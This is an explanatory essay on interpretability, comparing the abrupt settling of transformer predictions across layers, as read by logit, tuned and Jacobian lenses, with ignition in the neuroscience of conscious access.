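# Abrupt settling of predictions across transformer layers, and whether it resembles neural ignition

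## A transformer's forward pass and ignition in the brain

Large language models, nearly all of which are transformers, predict the next word of a text by passing the text through a stack of layers. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The prediction comes out of the last layer, but researchers can also decode predictions from the layers in between. The decoded prediction often changes several times before it settles, and the settling sometimes takes only a layer or two. Neuroscientists describe a process in people that sounds similar, called ignition, in which brain activity shifts abruptly into a strong, widespread state when a faint image or sound becomes conscious.

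Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, worked through a clear case of such settling. They gave GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, a short quiz that named Paris as the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. For the first several layers neither "Poland" nor "Warsaw" made any headway in the decoded prediction. By layer 18 the top word was "Poland". Layer 19 replaced it with "Warsaw", which stayed on top through the remaining layers and became the output. Merullo and colleagues saw the same order of events when models had to capitalize a word or put a verb in the past tense, and they saw it in most of the models they tried, which ran from 124 million to 176 billion parameters. The switch came roughly two thirds of the way up. (They plotted only prompts that the models answered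 correctly.)

Other prompts settle at other depths. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, "Lincoln" is the top prediction after "Abraham" from the first layer, "moon" overtakes "planet" only at the second-to-last layer, and "second" reaches the top at the last layer in a prompt about the speed of light. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that later layers replace 60 to 80% of the early top-ranked guesses in four open models.

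Does the arrival of "Warsaw" resemble ignition, or does it only look that way on a plot? The question became more pressing in 2026, when Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They reported that Claude models have a small, widely used set of representations that plays a role like the brain's "workspace", but left open whether contents enter it through anything like ignition. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists behind the workspace theory of the brain, replied in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated" in these models, though they said newer results on ambiguous inputs went some way towards demonstrating it.

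### One pass through the layers

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 entries for GPT-2). An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers in GPT-2 Medium. The model then keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. At the start, this vector encodes little more than which token is there. By the end, the vector at the last position holds the information the model uses to predict the next token.

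Each layer changes these vectors in two steps. First, the attention block compares the vector at each position with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions. This is the only step that moves information between positions. In the Polish prompt, the prediction forms at the final colon, so attention has to bring "Poland" there from the question. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) block then applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. Researchers think MLP blocks supply much of the factual knowledge a model learned in training.

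For the vector $x_\ell$ entering layer $\ell$ at one position, the two steps are

$$\tilde{x}_\ell = x_\ell + \text{Attn}_\ell(\text{norm}(x_\ell)), \qquad x_{\ell+1} = \tilde{x}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(\text{norm}(\tilde{x}_\ell)).$$

(The attention term also depends on earlier positions, which the notation leaves out.) Both steps add to the vector, so at any depth it is the original embedding plus the sum of every update so far.

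In the Warsaw example, the vector still decoded as "Poland" after the attention step of layer 19, and it decoded as "Warsaw" once the MLP's output was added. Merullo and colleagues then inserted MLP updates of this kind into runs on an unrelated prompt, which repeated three random words and a country name and stopped just before the country name was due again. Where the prompt had led the model to represent "China", the inserted update promoted "Beijing". Across the countries they tested, the right capital became the top token in only 21.3% of cases. The intervention also seemed to require replacing several MLP blocks at once, which they took as a sign that the model probably spreads the update over several layers.

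The "norm" in the equations is layer normalization. It rescales a vector to a standard size before each block works on it, so the blocks respond mainly to the vector's direction. One more normalization comes after the last layer, and then the unembedding, a fixed matrix with one row $u_t$ per vocabulary token $t$, produces a score, or logit, for every token. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities:

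$$z_t = u_t \cdot \text{norm}(x_{\text{final}}), \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}.$$

The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, called the logit margin: $p_a/p_b = e^{z_a - z_b}$. With a margin of 2, one token is about 7.4 times as probable as the other. When the margin changes sign, the other token becomes more probable. The simplest way to decode an intermediate layer is to apply the model's final decoding step to that layer's activations.

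Two features of a transformer matter for any comparison with the brain. First, each layer has its own weights and runs once per pass, in a fixed order, so layer 19 cannot affect layer 5 at the same position during that pass. Second, the pass is deterministic, so the same prompt gives the same logits every time, apart from small numerical effects. Randomness enters only afterwards, when a program draws a token from the probabilities, appends it to the text and starts the next pass.

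### The workspace theory and ignition

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain consists largely of specialized processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and without awareness. He argued that consciousness comes from a shared workspace connecting them. Dehaene, Naccache and the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux turned this into a theory about neurons. In their version, cells with long-range connections, densest in prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex, amplify one piece of information, keep it active and make it available to the rest of the brain. A person can then report it, remember it briefly and reason with it. The theory concerns access to information, and whether it also accounts for subjective experience is disputed.

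In the theory, information enters the workspace through ignition. The term comes from older work on assemblies of neurons. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, gave it a precise meaning using a simulated network of areas labelled A to D, with A and B nearest the input. Every stimulus sent a short pulse through A and B, and the pulse died away if the stimulus was shorter than a threshold duration. When the stimulus lasted longer, firing spread to C and D, these higher areas sent excitation back down, and the loop settled into a long-lasting reverberating state. The active neurons were a limited set that all coded for one object, and they inhibited neurons coding for competing objects.

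Dehaene and Naccache describe the same event in real brains as late (about 250 milliseconds after the stimulus), sudden, nonlinear and self-amplifying, ending in a sustained and widely distributed state. A stimulus exactly at threshold triggers it on some trials and not others, so the distribution of responses has two peaks. Recordings from inside the skull fit the case where ignition fails. Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, flashed words to ten patients who had electrodes in their brains. Words hidden by a mask still set off activity in several cortical areas, mostly within the first 300 milliseconds, but without coherent activity over long distances. Gaillard and colleagues interpreted this as a feedforward wave that quickly dissipates.

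### Masked digits and vowels in noise

Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, looked for the threshold for conscious access by varying the strength of a stimulus in small steps. They showed twelve volunteers a digit for 16 milliseconds, then a mask of four letters around the same spot. The delay between digit and mask took one of six values from 16 to 100 milliseconds, and longer delays made the digit easier to see. On each trial the volunteers judged whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5, then moved a cursor along a scale from "not seen" to "maximal visibility".

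The share of "seen" trials rose steeply between delays of 33 and 66 milliseconds, with an average midpoint of 43.9 milliseconds. At intermediate delays, most ratings were near zero or near the maximum, with a dip about a quarter of the way along the scale. At delays of 50 and 66 milliseconds, people still processed the digit on trials where they reported seeing nothing, since they compared it with 5 better than chance.

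During the task, 128 scalp electrodes recorded the brain's electrical response (EEG). The earliest waves hardly changed with the delay. Some later waves grew with it, rising fast at first and then levelling off. Only the P3, a positive wave that peaks at around 370 milliseconds, followed the S-shaped curve of the volunteers' reports, and responses at different delays diverged sharply only from about 270 milliseconds. Del Cul and colleagues then held the delay at 50 milliseconds and compared seen with unseen trials in the nine volunteers who had enough of both. The brain's response was the same until roughly 270 milliseconds, after which seen digits produced the larger wave. The estimated sources of this late activity covered frontal, parietal and temporal cortex.

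This timing counts against the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's view that earlier local feedback loops in the visual areas are enough for awareness. It isn't conclusive, because scalp recordings could miss early differences that finer methods would detect. Del Cul and colleagues acknowledged this, and that some of their statistical results were only weakly significant. Their data are also correlational, because they didn't disrupt the late activity to see whether perception failed.

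An S-shaped average also doesn't show whether individual trials split into two outcomes, a gap that Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) set out to close in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*. Suppose the average response to a borderline stimulus is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every trial may have given about 0.5, or half may have given 0 and half 1. Only the second case is a bifurcation, in which the same stimulus leads to two different outcomes. The spread across trials can be used to distinguish the two cases. If responses really split, the spread should be small for very weak and very strong stimuli and peak in between.

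Sergent and colleagues played two French vowels, hidden in continuous noise, to 20 people at five levels of loudness relative to the noise, 160 times per level. In one session the listeners identified each vowel and rated how audible it was. Near threshold, the distribution of ratings had two peaks, and the spread of ratings was largest there in every participant. In the EEG, the average response rose nonlinearly with loudness even in the first 200 milliseconds or so, but its spread stayed flat or rose steadily. From around 250 milliseconds, the spread peaked at the threshold levels. The bifurcation model fit the data better than a one-peaked nonlinear model for most of the period from 250 to 700 milliseconds, and worse before and after. Within that window, the fitted model could also sort heard from unheard trials with a score above 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even though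 it was not given the listeners' reports.

In another session, the same people heard the same sounds while doing unrelated tasks. The P3 disappeared, but late activity lasting up to about 700 milliseconds remained. Its spread still peaked, and it predicted whether people said the sound was on their mind when a question interrupted them. So the P3, Del Cul's main marker, seems to be largely related to reporting, while the bifurcation occurs even without a report. It is uncertain how widespread the late activity is without a task involving the sounds. Sergent and colleagues could not rule out that it came only from the temporal lobes and that the apparent frontal activity was an artefact of estimating sources from scalp recordings.

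### Four claims inside one word

"Ignition" therefore bundles together several claims that can hold or fail separately:

1. An input-strength threshold. As the input grows stronger in small steps, the response stays low and then switches to high over a narrow range, as the reports did between 33 and 66 milliseconds in the masking experiment.
2. Bimodality for borderline inputs. Responses near the threshold fall into two groups with few in between. In people the same stimulus can land in either group. A deterministic forward pass can't do that, so a test on a language model has to use many slightly different borderline inputs.
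3. Self-amplification through recurrent loops. Activity grows because it feeds back on itself, from the higher areas to the lower ones and up again.
4. Maintenance after the input has gone. The state keeps itself going. A 200-millisecond vowel left a split in brain activity that lasted until about 700 milliseconds.

The evidence for these claims is uneven even in the brain. Del Cul and Sergent measured the threshold and the two peaks fairly directly. The evidence for the loops comes mostly from anatomy and simulations such as Dehaene and Changeux's, since neither EEG experiment interrupted a loop. The last two claims are hard to apply to a transformer, because a single pass has no route back to earlier layers and the prompt stays available throughout.

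A sharp change from one layer to the next does not by itself amount to any of the four. The Warsaw example uses a single, unvaried prompt, so it can't reveal a threshold or two peaks. The update also doesn't look like amplification of a lead "Warsaw" already had, because the same update turns "China" into "Beijing" in another context. And "Warsaw" may have stayed on top simply because no later layer added enough in favour of another word. In the brain, too, a fast rise is not enough to show ignition, since the early waves in the masking experiment rose within tens of milliseconds whether or not the person saw the digit.

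These abrupt replacements can be ordinary steps in a calculation. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and decoded its layers with their own method. On a scale where 100 is the last layer, 21 reached the top rank around layer 71, 42 replaced it about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, reached the top rank only in the final layers. When they altered the activity at different depths, the depths that mattered for each number matched the decoded order.

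## Reading a prediction from an intermediate layer

The unembedding turns the last layer's vector into a score for every word. Earlier layers have no decoder of their own, so reading a word from layer 19 requires choosing something to stand in for the layers after it. Researchers call any method for doing this a lens. The simplest, the logit lens, skips the remaining layers and decodes the vector as it is. The tuned lens uses a map trained to imitate the effect of those layers, and the Jacobian lens uses an average of how they pass on small changes. The choice of lens matters for the comparison with ignition because a jump in the decoded prediction can come from the model or from the lens, in which case it is a read-out artifact.

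### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in a post titled *interpreting GPT*. The method applies the model's final normalization and its unembedding matrix $W_U$ to the vector $x_\ell$ entering any layer $\ell$:

$$\text{logit lens}(x_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(x_\ell)\big).$$

The final vector is $x_\ell$ plus whatever layers $\ell$ onwards contribute:

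$$x_{\text{final}} = x_\ell + \sum_{k \ge \ell} F_k(x_k).$$

The logit lens sets that sum to zero. Its output is what the model would predict if all the remaining layers added nothing.

Reading a prediction from an intermediate layer works only if the layers share a coordinate system, so that the direction that represents "Warsaw" at the last layer also represents it in the middle. The architecture doesn't guarantee this. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at each layer and still carry out the same computation as GPT-2, but its intermediate vectors would decode to nonsense. Such rotations are unlikely because each layer adds to the existing vector, which keeps the coordinates the same by default. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that training usually includes, also makes them unlikely because it favours many small changes over a few big ones.

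The assumption held up fairly well for GPT-2. nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest version, which has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, as it processed part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The early guesses were mostly wrong but often reasonable. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later changed to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the early guess was "million" and the final prediction was a comma, but the next word in the text was "billion".

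Another of the post's examples is harder to interpret. The prompt began with the statement that people who say "plasma" sometimes mean a state of matter. A second, unfinished sentence repeated the words "when people say", and GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word. The word ranked low until the last few layers, then rose to first. The model must have kept some record of the earlier "plasma" to copy it, and the word did stay unusually high in the rankings at the position where it first occurred. The model may have copied the word to the last position only in the late layers, or the word may already have been there in a form that the unembedding doesn't decode. The logit lens can't distinguish these possibilities, and nostalgebraist warned that it shows only some of what is in the vectors.

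The lens did much worse on other models. When nostalgebraist tried it on GPT-Neo, an open model family, it gave nothing useful. Keeping the model's last layer in the decoder, so that the lens skips only the layers between $\ell$ and the last one, helped only partly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports similar trouble with two more open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half the layers of both, the top-ranked token was often the input token, the one the model had just read, rather than a plausible next token. In GPT-2, the input token almost never ranks first after the first layer. Anyone who took the BLOOM plots at face value would conclude that the model repeats its input through most of its layers and then abruptly starts predicting.

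Even where the decoded words make sense, the lens favours some of them over others. Belrose and colleagues measured this by averaging each layer's decoded probabilities over a large amount of text and comparing the result with the same average for the final output. An early layer may have little idea which word comes next in a particular sentence. An unbiased lens would still get the overall word frequencies right, just as a forecaster who knows only the season can be right about how often it rains. The measure of mismatch was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the final average $p$ and the lens average $q_\ell$:

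$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}.$$

This measure is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows when $q_\ell$ gives too little probability to tokens that $p$ favours. For GPT-Neo-2.7B it was 4 to 5 bits in most layers, which means the lens gave the tokens the model outputs roughly 16 to 32 times too little probability. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, differ by 0.0068 bits.

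This makes it risky to treat a logit-lens plot as a record of the model revising its prediction. Belrose and colleagues argue that a rational reasoner's beliefs shouldn't move in a direction that an observer could predict, because the reasoner would already have made the move. Logit-lens probabilities do move predictably, towards the tokens that the lens underrates, so some of the movement in any such plot has nothing to do with the prompt.

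They traced the problem to two sources. First, later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, in which case the logit lens gives the decoder a vector unlike any it normally receives. Second, the coordinates drift between layers. In Pythia 12B, the vectors' patterns of variation become less similar as the layers get farther apart, and layer 4 introduces two directions whose values are so large that they dominate the rest. With those two directions removed, the drift is smooth from layer to layer, but the patterns often change sharply at the final layer, the one the unembedding was made for.

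### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a correction for each of these problems. Every layer gets its own matrix $A_\ell$ and constant vector $b_\ell$, and the lens applies both before decoding:

$$\text{tuned lens}_\ell(x_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

The matrix translates layer $\ell$'s coordinates into those of the final layer, and the constant stands in for what the missing layers add on average. Together they form an affine map, which has about a million parameters per layer for GPT-2 Medium.

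Training leaves the model itself alone and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, so as to minimize the average KL divergence between the model's final output and the lens output:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, \text{tuned lens}_\ell(x_\ell)\big)\big].$$

The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction, not the next word in the text. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training wouldn't reward the lens for learning things about language that the model hadn't learned. They started each matrix at the identity, so the untrained lens is the same as the logit lens, and trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set takes under an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

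The usual measure of such predictions is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a predictor has for the next word. For the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth. Its perplexity also varied less between separately trained models, and its bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B was much lower. For BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens had lower perplexity whether or not the lens kept the model's last layer. On a GPT-Neo-2.7B prompt that Belrose and colleagues plotted, the tuned lens gave interpretable words before layer 21 and the logit lens did not.

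They also found that a map trained for one layer works nearly as well on neighbouring layers. The penalty for moving a map to another layer was larger when the two layers' patterns of variation were less alike (rank correlation −0.78). This supports gradual drift and suggests that the coordinates rarely change abruptly between adjacent layers.

A trained lens could reach low perplexity by relying on some incidental pattern in the vectors that the later layers never use. Belrose and colleagues tested for this. For the lens at a given layer, they searched for the direction whose removal changed the lens output most, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Removing a direction means replacing a vector's component along it with the average value of that component. They then removed the same directions from the model's own vectors and let the remaining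 layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model.

In a second test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the most influential directions with values from a different text and checked whether the lens output and the final output shifted the same way. The two shifts agreed more in later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

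I think these checks are good evidence that the lens draws on information that the model uses. They are weaker evidence of when the model reaches its prediction, because the later layers still run after the intervention. Information that those layers use to compute the answer would pass the checks as easily as the finished answer.

The main objection to the tuned lens is that its training can teach it to imitate the computation of later layers. Suppose the layers after $\ell$ computed an exactly affine function of the vector, so that $x_{\text{final}} = M x_\ell + c$. Training would then find $A_\ell = M$ and $b_\ell = c$, and the lens would give the model's final answer at layer $\ell$, before the later layers had computed it. Real layers are nonlinear, so the lens can only anticipate the part of their computation that a fixed affine map can imitate, and nobody knows in advance how large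 that part is for a given prompt.

In an appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared lenses on Claude models. On prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to skip the step and give the eventual output. They attribute this to the lens inferring from early signals what kind of word the answer will be, then giving the most likely word of that kind. In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came entirely from the constant $b_\ell$, and without it the two lenses gave nearly identical outputs. They conclude that the lens is "ignoring the input" at those depths. That seems slightly too strong, since the vector still passes through the lens, but the correction responsible for the improvement is the same for every prompt.

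Gupta and colleagues defend the tuned lens against the concern that its training taught it to favour common words. With this lens, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B were among the ten most common tokens in English text, against about a third of the model's final predictions. With the logit lens, rare tokens dominated the early layers, probably because most of the vocabulary is rare and a lens that can't decode a vector picks more or less at random. To test whether training caused the tuned lens's preference, Gupta and colleagues trained a new one in which the word "the" counted a thousand times less, and "the" still came second among the early layers' top guesses. This makes the weighting of common words in training an unlikely cause. It doesn't settle whether the early layers themselves predict common words, because a lens that gets little usable information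 from a vector will fall back on average word frequencies, where "the" also ranks high.

Their stronger evidence comes from an experiment that doesn't depend on the lens. They took the vector at one layer while a model judged whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter after an early insertion, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a late one. In GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B, the layer where this changed matched the layer where the tuned lens first ranked the four letters on top. It did not match in Llama 3 8B, where stray words such as "neutral" stayed among the lens's top tokens and delayed its estimate.

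### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, doesn't train anything to match the output. It asks what would happen to the final vectors if the intermediate vector changed slightly. For vectors, the derivative that answers this is a matrix called the Jacobian, in which each entry gives the change in one component of the final vector per unit change in one component of the intermediate one. The lens averages this matrix over many prompts, over positions $i$ in each prompt, and over all positions $j$ from $i$ onwards:

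$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\, i,\, j \ge i}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},\,j}}{\partial x_{\ell,\,i}}\right], \qquad \text{Jacobian lens}(x_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell x_\ell)\big).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the same as the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text like that used in pretraining. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they took the derivative of the next-to-last layer's vector because including the last layer sometimes made the output noisier.

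The Jacobian for one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with the specific way that prompt uses the concept. Averaging over unrelated prompts keeps the general tendency. Attention can carry information from one position to any later one, so a vector may affect a word many tokens away without affecting the next one. Averaging over later positions includes these effects, which a lens based only on the next token would miss.

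The result is a list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce now or later. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the Jacobian lens ranked "orange" first over a range of layers, with "lemon" sometimes near the top. In the final layers, the top word switched to "edly", the rest of "crookedly". The middle layers held a concept that the model was not about to write, and the last few layers held the next token. So although the switch looks abrupt on a plot, it was not a change in the model's prediction of the next word.

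That makes the Jacobian lens a poor tool for tracking next-token predictions. Through most of the network, it matched the model's actual output worse than the other two lenses did. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a feature, since they didn't design it for that purpose. They tested it on six sets of prompts whose intermediate concept they knew in advance, counting a success when the concept appeared among the top-ranked tokens at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step questions and associations, and large on the other four sets, which included arithmetic and rhyming poetry. The tuned lens came last overall and found almost nothing on two sets. On those two, the next token after the tested position was uninformative, so a lens trained to predict it had little chance. The tests therefore measure what the Jacobian lens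 was built to find, and the lenses would rank differently on ordinary next-word predictions.

The interventions are more persuasive. On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses. Swapping one concept's direction for another's also changed the answer to match more often with the Jacobian lens, in models of three sizes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes the logit and tuned lenses as correlational because a decoded word shows what someone could recover from the vector, not what the model does with it. Belrose and colleagues' interventions weaken this criticism slightly for the tuned lens, but they tested its directions in general, not whether the model was using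 any particular decoded word.

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models, which take images as well as text, whether a certain object was in a picture. They then trained simple classifiers to recover information about the image from the models' internal vectors, the final scores, or the tuned-lens scores at each layer. Even classifiers given only the tuned-lens scores for "yes" and "no" recovered much about the image that was irrelevant to the question. So the path of these two scores through the layers can vary with details that have no bearing on the answer.

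The Jacobian lens has weaknesses of its own:

- It can name only concepts that fit in one token. Barez and colleagues' example is "photoperiodism", which a model may split into pieces, so that "photo" in the lens output could belong to any of several words.
- Its output is noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, where $J_\ell$ does little better than the logit lens.
- A single average per layer hides how much the Jacobian changes with the prompt and the position. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a version that sorts each layer's vectors into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and combines the eight results.
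- The choice of target layer matters. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that taking the derivative of the final state, as on a standard model, fails on models that run the same layers repeatedly.

The objection to the tuned lens also partly applies to this lens. In the affine case above, the Jacobian at the same position is exactly $M$, so the lens decodes $M x_\ell$. It omits the constant $c$, which rules out gains from a fixed correction, but it keeps the later layers' linear computation. A word in its output may therefore be one that the later layers usually produce from this vector, rather than one that the vector already encodes in some finished form. Averaging over prompts limits this problem, because only effects that hold across many contexts survive.

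### One prompt, three trajectories

Gurnee and colleagues ran all three lenses on a prompt where the model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red". The layer numbers below run from 0 to 100 (the last layer), and the boundaries are approximate.

| Layers | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 to 58 | fragments such as "vah" and "valea" | "red" | "color" |
| 58 to the last few | "Mars", then "red" | "red" | "Mars", then "red" |
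| last few | "red" | "red" | "red" |

The vectors are the same in every column. The tuned lens shows a prediction that had settled by layer 38 and did not change afterwards. The logit lens shows noise, then "Mars", then the answer, which could suggest that the prediction arrived suddenly. The Jacobian lens shows a sequence of steps that began earlier, with the topic of the question. Gurnee and colleagues chose their example prompts to illustrate the other lenses' failures, so the contrast is probably sharper here than on a typical prompt.

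The tuned lens may produce "red" early because the vector at layer 38 already contains enough to identify Mars's colour, or because the vector indicates only that the answer will be a colour and the lens outputs a likely one. Replacing Mars with a planet of another colour would help to distinguish these explanations, because a generic guess would stay "red" in the early layers.

On ordinary text, the lenses' agreement also depends on depth. Gurnee and colleagues found almost no overlap between the three lenses' top tokens in the first third of the layers. Between depths of about 38 and 58, the Jacobian and logit lenses assigned increasingly similar directions to each word but still rarely agreed on the top token. From about 62 to 92, their outputs converged, while the tuned lens's output remained different from both. All three necessarily agreed in the last few layers, where little or nothing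 remains for a lens to replace.

The lenses also give different results in a much smaller open model. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applied two of them to Google's 34-layer Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Under the logit lens, the lower layers gave tentative continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. Under the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before body parts such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it at layer 25. On this one prompt, the first sign of the spider appeared about five layers earlier under the Jacobian lens than under the logit lens.

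The choice of lens also changes how steep the average trajectory looks. *Darkness Visible* reports how often each lens ranked the correct next token first for GPT-2 Small, using the same 204,800 tokens. Over the last five of the 12 layers, the rate rose from 10.8% to 39.0% under the logit lens and from 19.0% to 39.0% under the tuned lens. The tuned lens therefore shows a late climb of 20 percentage points, close to 30% smaller than the 28 points under the logit lens.

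## When a prediction settles, and how sharply

A lens gives a top-ranked token at every layer. To say when a prediction settled, researchers have to pick one of those layers, and papers differ in how they pick it.

### Which layer counts

The usual choice is the commitment layer, the first layer from which the top token no longer changes and equals the model's output. If $\hat{y}_\ell$ is the top token at layer $\ell$ and $L$ is the last layer, the commitment layer is

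$$c = \min\{\ell : \hat{y}_k = \hat{y}_L \text{ for all } k \ge \ell\}.$$

The idea comes from image recognition, where Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) introduced it as "prediction depth" in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. They gave every layer its own simple classifier instead of a lens. Each classifier found the 30 training images with the most similar vectors at that layer and chose a label from theirs. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which all these classifiers agree with the network's final answer. Predictions settled earlier for clear images than for confusing or mislabelled ones. Average depth was smallest for pictures of clothing and largest for a dataset with 100 kinds of object. Predictions that settled early were also more often correct, and separately trained networks agreed on them more often.

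Baldock and colleagues measure settling against the network's final answer, though they considered using the true label. The choice can change the result. Suppose a text continues with "moon", and a lens applied to an eight-layer model gives these top words in order: "the", "moon", "the", "planet", "moon", "planet", "planet", "planet". The correct word first reaches the top at layer 2. The model's incorrect output, "planet", first reaches the top at layer 4 and stays there from layer 6 on, so layer 6 is the commitment layer. Any of these three layers could be taken as the depth at which the prediction formed.

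Every prediction has a commitment layer, even one that never settled. If the top token changes at the last layer, that layer is the commitment layer. The commitment layer can be identified only in hindsight, because nobody can tell at layer 6 whether layers 7 and 8 will change the answer. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), which studies 24-layer models that make predictions from tables of data, therefore calls the measure "retrospective". It also counts how often the top answer changed, which separates a prediction that switched once from one that went back and forth. Most predictions in those models settled early, but more than a quarter did not.

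None of these numbers measures how sharply a prediction settles. A token whose probability rises from 49% to 51% at layer 6 has the same commitment layer as one whose probability rises from 1% to 99% there. Measuring sharpness also requires the probabilities or logit margins before and after the change.

### GPT-2 Small, layer by layer

*Darkness Visible* uses the tuned lens on Wikipedia text to record the layer at which the correct next word first becomes the model's top prediction. The table gives its results for the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, numbered from 0. Each gain is the difference from the previous row.

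| Layer | Correct word ranked first (%) | Gain (points) | Correct for the first time (% of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 3.5 | | 3.5 |
| 0 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 9.7 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 10.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 11.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 16.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 19.0 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 24.6 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 29.7 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 34.9 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 37.3 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
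| 11 | 39.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Never | | | 53.0 |

No single layer is where predictions form. First correct predictions arrive at every depth, and no layer accounts for more than 6.2% of tokens. Layer 0 probably does so well because some words follow almost automatically from the previous one, as "Lincoln" follows "Abraham", and because a guess such as "the" is often right. Accuracy then barely moves until layer 5. It climbs fastest at layers 7 to 9, by 5.3 points a layer, and *Darkness Visible* calls these layers the decision phase. The gains at layers 5 and 6 fall in between, so the phase has no clear beginning. If most predictions settled in one event at a common depth, one row of the table would contain a large jump, and none does. (The average could still hide jumps that happen at different depths for different tokens.)

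*Darkness Visible* labels the last column "first lock-in", but the correct word can lose the top rank after reaching it. The column adds up to about 47% of tokens, while only 39% are correct at the last layer, so on roughly 8% of tokens the correct word ranked first at some depth but not at the end. On the 53% of tokens outside the column, the tuned lens never ranked the correct word first. The model still settled on a prediction for those tokens, but a measure based on the correct word can't show when.

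This is one small model on one kind of text, so the depths in the table shouldn't be carried over to larger models.

### Early guesses and later replacements

Gupta and colleagues use a pattern they call "guess-then-refine" to explain why some words appear in much earlier layers than others. Early layers have little context, so their best guess is a word that is common in general, and later layers replace it as context accumulates. In Pythia-6.9B, the final output differed from the first layer's top token almost 80% of the time when that token was one of the ten most common in English, and nearly always when it was outside the hundred most common.

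Gupta and colleagues also sorted predictions by part of speech, using 100,000 text fragments per model and category, and recorded the first layer at which the eventual output ranked first. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives at about layer 20. They conclude that models use fewer layers to predict easier words.

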